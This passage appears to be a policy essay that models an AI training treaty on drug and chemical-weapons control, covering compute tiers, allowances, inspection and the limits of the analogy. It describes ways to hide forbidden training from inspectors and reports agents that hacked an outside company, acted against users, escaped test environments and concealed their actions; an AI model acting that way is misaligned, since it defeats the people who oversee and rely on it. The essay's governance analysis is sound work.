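From 1968 until 2021, the University of Mississippi grew all the cannabis that American scientists could legally use in research, under a federal contract. Researchers complained that it was weaker and more poorly prepared than what patients were buying from state-licensed shops. Even a well-run trial with federal cannabis could therefore reveal little about the products on sale.

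In 2001 Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, applied to grow a second supply of cannabis for research. A DEA judge recommended approval in 2007, but the DEA refused in 2009. It relied partly on the Single Convention, which requires countries that allow cannabis growing to control the crop through a government agency, as they must for opium. The DEA read the treaty more strictly than it had to, since the treaty does not limit a country to one farm, and India meets the same rule with thousands of licensed opium farmers. The DEA began to register other growers in 2021.

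From 1999 to 2015, cannabis trials also had to pass a federal review that no other Schedule I drug faced. Sue Sisley, a physician in Arizona, received the FDA's permission in 2011 to test cannabis in veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder, but the first veterans did not enroll until 2017. Some of that delay had other causes, since her university dismissed her in 2014 and she had to find a new site. When the results appeared in 2021, none of the three types of cannabis had worked better than a placebo.

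### Did the rules hold science back?

By the mid-1960s scientists had published more than a thousand papers on psychedelic treatment, covering about 40,000 patients. About a decade later, clinical research had almost stopped. Supporters of reform blame the 1971 treaty and Schedule I, which the United States created in 1970.

Scheduling appears to have finished a decline in LSD research that had already begun. After the thalidomide disaster, a 1962 US law required researchers to get federal permission to test new drugs and companies to prove that their drugs worked. The historian Matthew Oram argues that LSD therapy did badly under these rules because LSD's effects are so obvious that a convincing placebo is nearly impossible. The Swiss company Sandoz, the main supplier, stopped distributing LSD in 1965. Many of the early papers also lacked control groups, so their number overstates how much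 useful knowledge was lost when they ceased.

Scarce funding explains part of the long gap that followed. Psychedelic trials resumed in the 2000s once private donors and later investors paid for them, even though the drugs were still in Schedule I. The US government did not fund a trial of psychedelic treatment again until 2021. Its spending on cannabis research favoured the study of harms. In 2015 the National Institute on Drug Abuse devoted only about a sixth of its budget for research on cannabis and related compounds to their possible benefits.

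The number of people registered with the DEA to study cannabis and its extracts rose from 384 in January 2017 to 542 two years later, so determined and well-funded researchers could register. But the count leaves out anyone who chose an easier subject instead. In 2017, the US National Academies reviewed the evidence on cannabis and concluded that its place in Schedule I impeded research.

Ketamine is a rough comparison because, like psilocybin, it alters perception and can relieve depression quickly, but it has never been in Schedule I. Researchers tested it widely from 2000 onwards, and the FDA approved a version for depression in 2019. Psilocybin trials started later and moved more slowly. Lighter controls cannot explain all of ketamine's head start, because it was already a cheap, familiar anaesthetic with a known safety record.

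Research on opioids is distorted in a different way. *Towards opioid access without excess*, which follows up the Lancet Commission's work, reports that about 90 per cent of the literature on opioid medicines concentrates on misuse and related harms. Almost 95 per cent of the available medical evidence comes from high-income countries, which have 15 per cent of the world's people. Funders and scientists study misuse, which is the problem that wealthy countries have. Schedule I cannot be the cause, because morphine is not in Schedule I in the United States.

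### The HALT Fentanyl Act

The U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) became law on 16 July 2025. It permanently places a whole family of fentanyl relatives in Schedule I, which it defines by five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule. Congress combined this ban with easier rules for research on every Schedule I drug:

- A scientist already registered to study a Schedule I or II drug can begin work on another 30 days after sending notice, without waiting for a reply.
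- For a scientist without such a registration, the government must either approve the application within 45 days or formally explain why it proposes to refuse.
- One registration can cover several sites in the same city or county under one institution, and colleagues can work under a registered researcher who accepts responsibility for them.
- Adding another drug from the same or a less strict schedule no longer requires a new inspection.
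- A registered Schedule I researcher whose drug is newly added to the schedule can continue, after applying within 90 days.

The first two rules cover only trials with FDA permission and work that the health, defence or veterans' departments conduct or fund. A privately funded laboratory studying a new compound in mice must still use the ordinary procedure. The Act also limits researchers to the quantity stated in their notice. They can ask for more by sending another notice, much as a government sends the INCB a supplementary estimate.

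Some scientists may be worse off. UCLA's *The HALT Fentanyl Act and Impact on Research* warns staff that they cannot legally keep a fentanyl relative without a registration, even if they made it before the law took effect. The right to continue existing work covers only scientists who already had a Schedule I registration. Congress ordered a study, due within a year, of fentanyl research under the faster procedure. It should give a first indication of whether the new deadlines are being met.

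### Cannabis moves partway

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to move cannabis from Schedule I to Schedule III, which is for drugs with an accepted medical use and a lower risk of dependence. On 28 April 2026 the DEA moved FDA-approved cannabis products and those covered by a state medical licence. According to National Law Review's *Marijuana Rescheduling Temporarily Paused* (2026), the agency then held hearings in June and July on whether to move the rest.

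A GAO report on 23 September interrupted the cannabis rescheduling process. It found that neither the DEA nor the FDA had complete written procedures for deciding which schedule a drug belongs in. Mondaq's *"Marijuana" Rescheduling Delayed, Again. What It Could Mean, And What Comes Next* (2026) points out that the GAO did not call the cannabis proposal wrong, and that the DEA had followed the health department's advice in all 84 completed cases the GAO could check. Opponents still asked the judge to reopen the hearing. *DEA Judge Denies Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents' Request To Reopen Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reports that he declined in October but accepted more written arguments.

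*DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reports that the parties had filed their last briefs by 6 November and that the judge had yet to make his recommendation. The head of the DEA must review that recommendation before the agency can issue a final rule, which opponents could challenge in court. They are already challenging the April rule, and the proposed deadline for final briefs in that case is 19 February 2027, according to *The Week In Weed* (Legal 500, 2026).

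In 1972, campaigners first petitioned the US government to take cannabis out of Schedule I. By contrast, officials can temporarily add a new drug to it on 30 days' notice.

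## How would schedules, licences and quotas work for AI training?

Most parts of an AI treaty modelled on drug control already exist, though a full treaty may not. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has compute thresholds, chip registers and inspectors. The drug treaties add schedules, permitted purposes and yearly estimates, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets governments keep small amounts of chemicals that it otherwise bans. The scheme described here combines these sources in the strongest form that looks workable. No government or organisation is known to have proposed it.

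### Five tiers of AI work

The scheme sorts AI work by compute, method and capability. A regulator can know the compute and method before a training run starts, because the developer has to submit the code and an estimate of the number of operations. Capability is unknown until someone tests the finished model. Compute and method therefore decide which tier a run starts in, and test results can move the model to a stricter tier.

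| Tier | What puts work in it | Who authorises it | What goes on record | Drug counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Training below 10²² FLOP | Nobody | Nothing, apart from large sales of chips | Codeine tablets, which need no import authorisation |
| Registered | Running existing models on a large cluster | The national authority, which licenses the site | The chips, their location and their hours of use | A wholesaler's licence for its business and premises |
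| Licensed | Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP with whitelisted methods | The national authority, then American and Chinese inspectors for each run | Code, data, operations used and saved copies of the model | Morphine, with its licences, permits and yearly estimate |
| Supervised | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP for a listed purpose; controlled research; models with a listed dangerous ability | The international technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | The same, plus everyone with access and every copy of the weights | LSD under Article 7 of the 1971 treaty |
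| Forbidden | Superintelligence; prohibited research; unauthorised runs above the limits | Nobody | Violations and what governments did about them | None, since the drafters of the 1961 treaty dropped absolute prohibition |

Suppose a university wants to train a medical model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Its government checks that the run fits within the country's yearly allowance for medical training. Inspectors check that the code uses only whitelisted methods, then approve the run in writing. After training, the university tests the model for abilities on an official list, which could start with the British draft's precursor skills, such as hacking without human direction. If the model has none of them, the university can use it under its licence. A model that can hack moves to the supervised tier, where the weights must stay at an approved site and any further training needs new permission.

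A developer might try to get round the ceiling by splitting a large run into ten smaller ones, each continuing from the weights the last one produced. The licence's ceiling should therefore apply to all the training behind a model, including that of any earlier model it started from.

The thresholds would also need regular revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, each year, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was. At that pace, the 10²⁴ limit would have to fall to about 3 × 10²³ after one year and 1 × 10²³ after two to keep the same abilities out of reach. The treaty's limits on research should slow this progress, but a single invention could still make a threshold too high before the next yearly review. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, saved about as much computation as two years of ordinary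 progress. The Director-General's power to change a threshold immediately would matter most after such a discovery.

### A yearly allowance for each purpose

Unlike the draft treaty, a scheme based on drug control would cap the yearly total of training as well as the size of each run. Each government would estimate how much training it needs for safety research, medicine and any other listed purpose in the coming year, and the technical body would confirm or query the figures. For each purpose:

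> approved training in the year ≤ confirmed estimate

With a medical estimate of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a country could approve six runs of 5 × 10²³ or thirty of 10²³.

The ceiling on each run is still needed alongside this allowance. Two half-kilogram parcels of morphine are as dangerous as one kilogram, but one large training run usually produces a more capable model than ten small ones using the same total computation. The allowance keeps the number of runs within what inspectors can examine and requires each government to explain what the training is for.

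Outside scientists should judge each estimate against specific research plans instead of the laboratories' order books, to avoid the kind of inflation that drove up the American oxycodone quota. Officials would also need a deadline for responding, like the 45 days that the HALT Fentanyl Act sets for some drug research, because an inspector could otherwise block a training run by never answering.

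### The compute balance

Article 21 of the Single Convention adds up what a country does with each drug. A data centre could account for its computation in much the same way:

> chips × effective speed × time = running existing models + approved training + idle time

Take a centre with 10,000 H100-class chips. At full speed each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but a realistic effective speed is about 4 × 10¹⁴. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, which gives a yearly capacity of:

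> 10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.26 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The centre's yearly return might look like this:

| Use | FLOP (× 10²⁴) | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Running existing models | 90 | 71 per cent |
| Approved training (twenty runs of 5 × 10²³) | 10 | 8 per cent |
| Idle time and repairs | 26 | 21 per cent |
| Total | 126 | 100 per cent |

A forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be 1 on this scale, or about 0.8 per cent of capacity. The operator could record it as idle time and the return would still balance. Even an honest return would be too imprecise to reveal the run, because a 1 per cent error in the assumed chip speed would change the total by more than the run itself. Using all its chips, the centre could finish the run in 69 hours, long before a quarterly return was due.

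Drug officials can check an exporter's figures against the importer's. Cloud customers could provide a similar check on the first line of the table, since each customer knows roughly how much computing it bought. But a developer that trains on its own chips has no trading partner whose records officials could compare with its own.

The balance also differs from Article 21 because computing time can't be stored. Unused morphine stays in the warehouse and reduces what a country may make next year, whereas an unused hour of computing is lost. A country that wants a reserve has to accumulate chips instead. Scher and colleagues would therefore let their Executive Council limit yearly production of AI chips to the number needed to replace old ones and allow modest growth. The effect of that limit would be closer to Article 21's than the effect of a limit on operations would be.

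### Registers, run permits and resident inspectors

A chip register would establish the capacity on the left side of the balance. Under the draft treaty, each country has 120 days to list the location, type and number of the chips in its large clusters, with serial numbers where available, and must update the list at least every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, much as a morphine exporter must wait for an authorisation. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify that it has been destroyed. The register would make it harder for chips to disappear from the records, but it would not show what they compute.

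Approving each run individually would give inspectors a list of permitted runs. They could then check whether a particular large job has a permit, which is easier than checking whether a year's totals are accurate to within 1 per cent.

The draft treaty provides for on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic to check what the chips are doing. The technical body could limit the speed of connections between chips, which would help inspectors tell permitted use of a model from forbidden training. It could also rerun some of the work an operator has declared and compare the results.

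Even a small number of these reruns could be effective. Suppose the operator disguises the 69-hour run as ordinary use of a chatbot and logs it in hourly entries. If inspectors rerun a random 2 per cent of entries, and a rerun always exposes a false one, the chance of catching at least one is:

> 1 − 0.98⁶⁹ ≈ 75 per cent

If they rerun 5 per cent, the chance rises to about 97 per cent. Real reruns would be less reliable, but the calculation shows why checking individual jobs is much more effective than checking totals.

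The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides a precedent for this kind of monitoring. It inspects civil nuclear sites using more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals, which mostly show whether anyone has moved or opened something. In a data centre, inspectors would also need to monitor what happens inside chips that never move, and the technology for that is immature. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that can securely report their own use, even if a government tries to cheat. Until then, their treaty would require operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

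These measures do not cover undeclared data centres. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. At the effective speed used above, 1,000 hidden chips could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, while 100 would take more than nine months. Secret centres of around a thousand chips are therefore the most serious gap in the scheme.

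### Small quantities under the Chemical Weapons Convention

A system modelled on the 1971 drug treaty would put supervised-tier AI work at national sites under direct government control, and the MAGIC proposal would put it in one international laboratory. The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests a third design, in which each country has one small site.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, like the drug treaties, uses schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and closely related substances with little or no other use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 chemicals have many. NACWC's *Thresholds*, from India's national authority for the convention, lists the yearly amounts that open a plant to inspection as 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes for Schedule 2, depending on the chemical, and 200 tonnes for Schedule 3. Plants generally have to make declarations at a tenth of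 these amounts. An AI treaty could copy this margin by requiring a short declaration at 10²¹ FLOP, well before a run needed approval. Officials would then know who was working just below the approval limit, but many more developers would have to file one.

The limits on Schedule 1 appear in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. A country may use these chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection against chemical weapons. It may hold no more than one tonne at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year. Most production must take place at a "single small-scale facility", where:

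- no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres
- all the vessels larger than 5 litres may together hold no more than 500 litres
- the production lines may not be set up for continuous operation

The annex also allows some production outside the single facility. A country may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes at one other site. Further sites may each make up to 10 kilograms a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for these three purposes do not have to declare anything. Each member country may have its own single facility. The convention had 193 members at the end of 2024, and the annex sets no worldwide total.

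The limit on equipment is the most useful idea here for AI. Inspectors at a chemical site do not have to rely on records alone, because small vessels cannot quickly produce a large stockpile. A supervised AI site could similarly be limited to, say, 1,000 H100-class chips. The site could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, but a run a hundred times larger would take almost eight years, which would give inspectors plenty of time to notice it.

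The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks Schedule 1 sites with visits and with instruments left on site. OPCW (2025) reports 11 inspections at 11 of these sites in 2024, which took 229 inspector days, or about 21 per site. Keeping one American and one Chinese resident inspector at each of 11 AI sites every day of the year would take 8,030 inspector days, more than twice the 3,530 that the OPCW spent on all its inspections and special missions in 2024.

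The convention also depends on governments' cooperation. Three countries missed the deadline for declaring their planned Schedule 1 work for 2026, according to OPCW (2026). Any member can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site it finds suspicious, but none did in 2024. Governments may have had no serious suspicions, or may have been unwilling to accuse one another publicly.

### Who would hold the weights?

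The three designs would give different people control of a finished model. Applied to AI, they might work like this:

| | National sites | One international facility | One small site per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Article 7 of the 1971 drug treaty | None in drug control; proposed in MAGIC | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Who runs it | A university, company or agency, under direct government control | An organisation belonging to the member states | A body approved by the government |
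| Who inspects it | National officials, joined by foreign inspectors | The member states | International inspectors, with instruments on site |
| Who holds the weights | The operator, with copies for the technical body on request | The facility | The site, which may share them only with another member after notice |
| Who gets the results | The operator, which may publish what inspectors clear | All members, under rules they agree | The national government, which must declare what it trained but not what it learned |
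| Main weakness | Many sites to watch | One group controls the most capable AI | Every government may want its own site |

The draft treaty sets the rule for the national sites. Inspectors may not take data out of a facility, but the technical body can demand copies of the model, including the finished version. Those copies would help it check what a developer had built, but they would also make its headquarters a target for thieves. Inspectors could avoid this risk by testing the model where it was trained, as long as they trusted the equipment there.

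The chemical convention has stricter rules on sharing. A country may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, usually after both have given 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass them on. A similar ban on passing on model weights would be hard to enforce, because a recipient could share a copy and still have the original to show inspectors.

Small national sites seem best for research below 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would accept them more easily than a foreign laboratory, and the limit on chips would still protect everyone if the records were false. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, a national site would give one country a model that its rivals were forbidden to build. Only a shared facility would avoid this, provided its members trusted the people in charge.

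### What companies and governments already do

Some AI companies now run a private version of the supervised tier. They keep a model's weights on their own servers and reserve its riskier abilities, such as advanced hacking, for vetted customers. This shows that outsiders can do useful work with a model without holding a copy. But the company chooses the customers, writes the conditions and profits from the access, as if a morphine manufacturer issued its own licences. The arrangement also starts only after the company has trained the model, so it does not limit what anyone builds.

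Most government rules likewise deal with testing and release. The European Union's AI Act provides for checks on high-risk systems against set standards before deployment. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report some test results but gave officials no veto. The administration's August 2026 framework is voluntary, at least on paper. None of these measures sets a yearly allowance or lists permitted purposes.

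### Carpenter's doubts about approval

In the supervised tier, officials would have to judge whether a proposed model was safe enough to build. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that regulators are ready to do this. They find that approval works for medicines partly because of conditions that AI does not yet meet.

Evidence about a medicine accumulates from thousands of patients who all take the same molecule. But developers and customers can alter an AI model by training it further or connecting it to new software. It is then unclear whether earlier test results still apply, or whether the altered model needs a new approval.

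Drug regulators also know many of the dangers to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. Nobody has comparable statistics for AI catastrophes. Companies use red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but testers tend to try what they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that banking regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An advanced model might also behave better in a test than in use.

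Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish the studies they commit to. For new drugs approved in 2008, companies had committed to 85 post-approval studies and had completed 26 of them five years later. AI developers face much less scrutiny than drug companies or banks, and have reasons to keep information about their models private.

Approval before sale would also come too late to prevent some harms from AI. A failed drug is usually harmless if it never goes on sale, but someone could steal and use a model that its developer never released.

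The tiered scheme avoids some of these difficulties because it requires permission before training and limits most runs by size. An inspector can count operations without knowing what a model might do. Carpenter and Ezell themselves note that large runs may be visible to the companies that supply the computing power. Carpenter wrote earlier, in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that approval is more feasible when there are few producers. Restricting large runs to a few registered sites would help create that condition.

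His doubts about testing are harder to answer. They apply to every run above 10²⁴ FLOP and to every test for a listed ability, and a licence does not improve the tests. Until the tests improve, the technical body should approve very little in the supervised tier.

Carpenter and Ezell do not think these obstacles are permanent. American drug law began in 1906 without a general power to approve medicines before sale. Congress added that power in the 1930s and did not require proof that drugs worked until 1962. Regulators developed their methods alongside advances in statistics and clinical trials. AI regulators could also start with lighter rules and learn from them, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this approach could fail if the first serious accident is hard to recover from.

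### Ball's objections to a medicine-style regulator

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, opposes a ban on superintelligence and doubts that a regulator modelled on the FDA would work well. He gave his reasons in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, in a debate with Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

Ball mainly objects to the definition of superintelligence. He expects that by about 2030 AI will solve hard mathematical problems, speed up science and write better code than any person, without necessarily being dangerous. A law against superintelligence might ban such a system just because it was capable. Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. It could list unacceptable harms, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, and require the company to show that its system would not cause them. He would also sort AI into risk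 classes, noting that fentanyl faces stricter standards than cough medicine.

Ball answered that a company cannot prove a negative. He said aviation regulators check specific properties of an aircraft's parts instead of demanding proof that it will never crash. Tegmark's example of nuclear power partly answers this, because he says a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. But engineers can make that calculation because they understand how reactors fail, and Carpenter's doubts suggest nobody could yet do the same for an advanced AI. The tiered scheme requires such proof only in its supervised tier, but its compute limits could still block the harmless system that Ball describes.

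He also warned that researchers have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to learn whether it is safe. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do this, and that group might become a monopoly or a "global governmental cartel". This is a strong objection to the single international facility. National sites would spread control more widely, but the American and Chinese vetoes would still let two governments control who could do the most advanced work.

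A regulator with broad powers might also attract lobbying from businesses that AI threatens. Ball expects these businesses to demand rules against job losses, for example, and to use those rules to block useful technology. A treaty could reduce this danger by letting regulators refuse licences only on listed safety grounds, but it could not stop countries from passing stricter laws of their own, as India did with morphine.

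Ball would prefer to begin with lawsuits over actual harm, let technical standards develop from experience, and control physical bottlenecks such as laboratories that make DNA to order. He came to support a narrow Californian AI law, SB 53, after OpenAI's o1 model showed in 2024 that AI could reason step by step. He also accepts that lawsuits are a poor remedy for the largest disasters, because damages from a pandemic could far exceed what any company could pay. Tegmark answered that learning from mistakes worked for cars but fails for a technology where one mistake is too many. Their real disagreement is over whether advanced AI is such a technology. In the debate Ball put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01 per cent, though he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot.

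Ball's last objection applies even to a regulator that works as intended. The FDA's trials measure average results across large groups of patients, which suited an earlier understanding of disease. He argues that they are poorly suited to treatments designed for one person's cancer, and that companies and officials who depend on the present system make it hard to change. The whitelist of training methods could become outdated in the same way. If researchers invented a method that made models easier to control, nobody could use it in a licensed run until the technical body added it to the list.

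## Where does the comparison with drugs break down?

A licensed exception works for morphine partly because chemists can identify it, patients use it up, and a hospital that mishandles it endangers a limited number of people. An AI model close to superintelligence might have none of these properties. AI regulators would have one advantage over drug officials, though, because advanced chips can't be grown like opium poppies.

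### Testing a powder and testing a model

A customs chemist can test a seized powder to identify the drug, but developers learn a model's abilities only after training, and may miss some even then. If a law banned only dangerous abilities, regulators would usually find a violation after the dangerous model existed.

Regulators can avoid this problem by listing inputs and methods instead, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does. Its definition of a training run includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for better settings, so a developer can't escape the limit by renaming part of the work. Developers can't lower their total by switching to a less precise number format, because the treaty uses the counting method that gives the higher figure. An inspector can apply these rules before a run starts, much as an Indian official licenses a poppy field before the farmer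 plants it.

A model's abilities can improve after training ends. Since OpenAI's o-series models, developers have gotten better answers by letting a model compute for longer on each question. Scher and colleagues call this an early sign that large training runs may become less important. Their whitelist of training methods does not cover techniques that leave the weights unchanged, such as prompting, although their research rules do cover better algorithms for running models. Two laboratories could therefore have the same legally trained model and get quite different abilities from it.

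The definition of AI is also a problem. Scher and colleagues admit that theirs may be broad enough to include a spellchecker. A definition limited to today's machine learning would encourage researchers to invent methods outside it, as chemists altered molecules to keep their drugs off the schedules. If the new methods needed little computing power, they would also stay below every threshold. An inspector can use a list of restricted inputs to prove that a run broke the rules, but not that a lawful run was safe.

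### Copies don't run out

Once buyers have used up a stolen consignment of morphine, the thieves have to steal again, which gives the police another chance to catch them. Someone who steals a model's weights needs to succeed only once, and police who recover one copy cannot know how many others exist.

The best reply is that weights can't be run without chips, but this mainly limits large-scale use. A thief who wanted to serve millions of users would need a large data centre, which the treaty would register and monitor. A small criminal group could still run a very large stolen model for its own purposes on hardware that no inspector would visit. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could own without declaring them, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes.

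The number of chips needed to run a model of a given ability is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of running openly available models and estimates that, after allowing for cheaper hardware, the computation required falls about threefold a year. Part of this drop comes from new, smaller models that match older, larger ones, so it does not fully apply to a stolen model file.

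A thief could, however, use the stolen model to train a smaller one that imitates it, a technique called distillation. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes an early example. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities and took only 3 per cent as much computation to train. Both models were tiny by current standards, so a thief distilling a current model might get worse results.

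A yearly allowance also works less well for AI models because they can be copied. Patients use up most of each year's morphine, but models accumulate. A country that approved six medical training runs a year would have sixty models after ten years, and a thief could choose the one with the weakest security. The authorities could order laboratories to delete weights they no longer needed, but inspectors could not confirm that every copy was gone.

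### Is supervised training the safe case?

Morphine is relatively safe in a hospital because doctors know what it does, and it endangers outsiders mainly when someone takes it out of the hospital. The most advanced AI could endanger outsiders while still inside the licensed facility.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 coordinated a hack of an outside company over several days. METR is a non-profit that tests advanced AI for dangerous abilities. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents. In May, METR had documented 44 cases at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of these agents broke out of test environments or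 tried to hide what they had done.

These agents were far from superintelligence, and the incidents do not show that containment is impossible. A supervised facility could cut all its outside network connections, which a company testing a commercial product has less reason to do. A licence could also require the kind of investigation METR wants after a serious incident, in which independent researchers can run the model and examine its training data. But drug inspectors mostly guard against thieves and dishonest staff, while AI inspectors would also have to guard against the model itself. Their usual way of checking whether a model is safe is to test it, and these agents got out while they were being tested.

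Scher and colleagues at MIRI think supervision would come too late if it began after a dangerous system had been trained. They want development to stop before then, because afterwards governments would also have to control every use of the system. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website of the book they draw on, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes a similar position. It supports exceptions for medical AI, but only with adequate oversight and if the systems "steer clear of dangerous generality".

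The case for a cautious joint project, such as the MAGIC laboratory, is stronger if the ban might fail. Scher and colleagues concede that world leaders may one day have to choose between the risk of keeping to the treaty while a secret project approaches superintelligence and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. A joint laboratory with years of experience would probably handle that emergency better than a national one set up in a hurry. It might also learn things about controlling advanced systems that nobody can learn from weak ones.

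The same laboratory would train people who knew how to build the forbidden system, and would hold weights worth stealing. After the July incidents, it should first have to show that it can contain models that already exist. It could do this without any new training above the treaty's limits, for example by letting outside teams set up agents to try to escape and recording whether the agents succeed. Failing these tests would be a good reason not to let the laboratory build a much more capable system, though passing them would not prove that it could contain one.

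### Can a ban survive one failure?

Drug control can succeed without being perfect. If thieves took 1 per cent of the morphine made in 2023, about 1.8 tons would reach the illegal market. That would do serious harm, but officials could tighten security to reduce theft the following year.

Scher and colleagues set a much stricter standard, under which nobody may create superintelligence "even once". They compare their treaty with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which people generally credit with limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. So few failures would be a success in drug control, but in MIRI's view one comparable failure with superintelligence could kill everyone.

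A small yearly risk also adds up over the decades that the ban might last. If the chance of a successful breach is 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in thirty years is:

> 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26 per cent

At 0.1 per cent a year, it is about 3 per cent.

For a single breach to be fatal, several things have to be true of superintelligence:

- Its makers cannot control it, or they use it to seize power.
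- It becomes too strong to stop before other governments react.
- Nobody else has defences or AI systems good enough to resist it.
- A secret project can build it with the chips and people it is able to hide.

The second and fourth assumptions depend partly on whether AI can rapidly improve itself. According to the essay from Epoch AI, researchers usually study this by estimating the returns to AI software research, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If the figure is above 1, AI systems that do research could improve themselves faster and faster. If it is below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the process eventually stalls. Existing estimates fall on both sides of 1, so the essay calls this acceleration plausible but uncertain. If large improvements also require large training runs, a secret project with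 few chips would advance slowly, and governments would have more time to find it.

On the third assumption, Scher and colleagues argue that even defences that would eventually work may arrive too late. For example, engineers might be able to secure every power grid and bank against AI hackers, but attackers could get the AI they need first. This argument is reasonable for some attacks, but it does not show that every defence would fail against a newly built superintelligence. Experts disagree most about the first assumption, that the makers of a superintelligence could not control it.

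Even if all four assumptions are correct, most violations of the treaty would not be fatal. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would break the law, but its model would probably be weaker than many that already exist. The largest training runs have likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Inspectors could punish the company and stop its next run. Scher and colleagues set the limit well below the level they consider dangerous, so the ban can tolerate some ordinary cheating.

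An imperfect ban could also be worth having because it would give researchers more time to work on alignment. If the fatal breach came after twenty years instead of two, they would have eighteen more years. Scher and colleagues accept that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though they doubt it would be enough. The all-or-nothing standard is therefore a good reason to want strong enforcement, without ruling out every ban that might eventually fail.

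### How fast must the compute limit fall?

A given amount of training compute produces a more capable model almost every year, because developers find better algorithms and data, whereas a gram of morphine is no stronger today than it was in 1961. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years to hold capability constant.

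The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives that study's central estimate as a halving of the required compute every 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold a year. The study's uncertainty range is roughly twofold to sixfold a year. An online essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, notes that three well-known estimates all imply halving times of six to eight months. However, one of the three concerns the cost of running models instead of training them, so their agreement is less reassuring than it appears.

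Several newer estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched an earlier model's ability with less compute. It found yearly reductions in compute of 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but called the method "quite unreliable". The Epoch AI essay also gives a guess of 10-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold.

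MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of these central figures. For each level of ability, its author fitted a trend line to the models that had reached that level with record-low compute between 2023 and 2025. The median line implied that compute efficiency improved 16-fold a year, and a weighted average implied 60-fold. The author expects about 20-fold over the next year, but would not be surprised by anything from 2-fold to 200-fold.

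The choice of estimate makes a large difference to the treaty. The table shows where the 10²⁴ limit would have to be after two years to keep the same abilities out of reach, and how long sixteen H100s would need to reach the new limit:

| Improvement a year | Limit after two years (FLOP) | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10²³ | 6 months |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
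| 10-fold | 10²² | 7 days |
| 20-fold | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 44 hours |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 5 hours |

At a threefold rate, officials would have to lower the limits regularly and begin monitoring smaller clusters, but the scheme could continue for some years. At a tenfold rate, the threshold for forbidden runs would fall within two years to the current threshold for needing a licence, leaving no middle band of licensed runs. A cluster too small to require declaration could then complete a forbidden run in a week.

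The highest figures probably overstate what would happen under a ban. MIRI's estimate measures how quickly developers catch up with abilities that someone has already achieved. Some developers catch up by training on the output of stronger models, and a ban would stop anyone from building new ones. But existing models would remain available, including many trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so developers could keep catching up with those.

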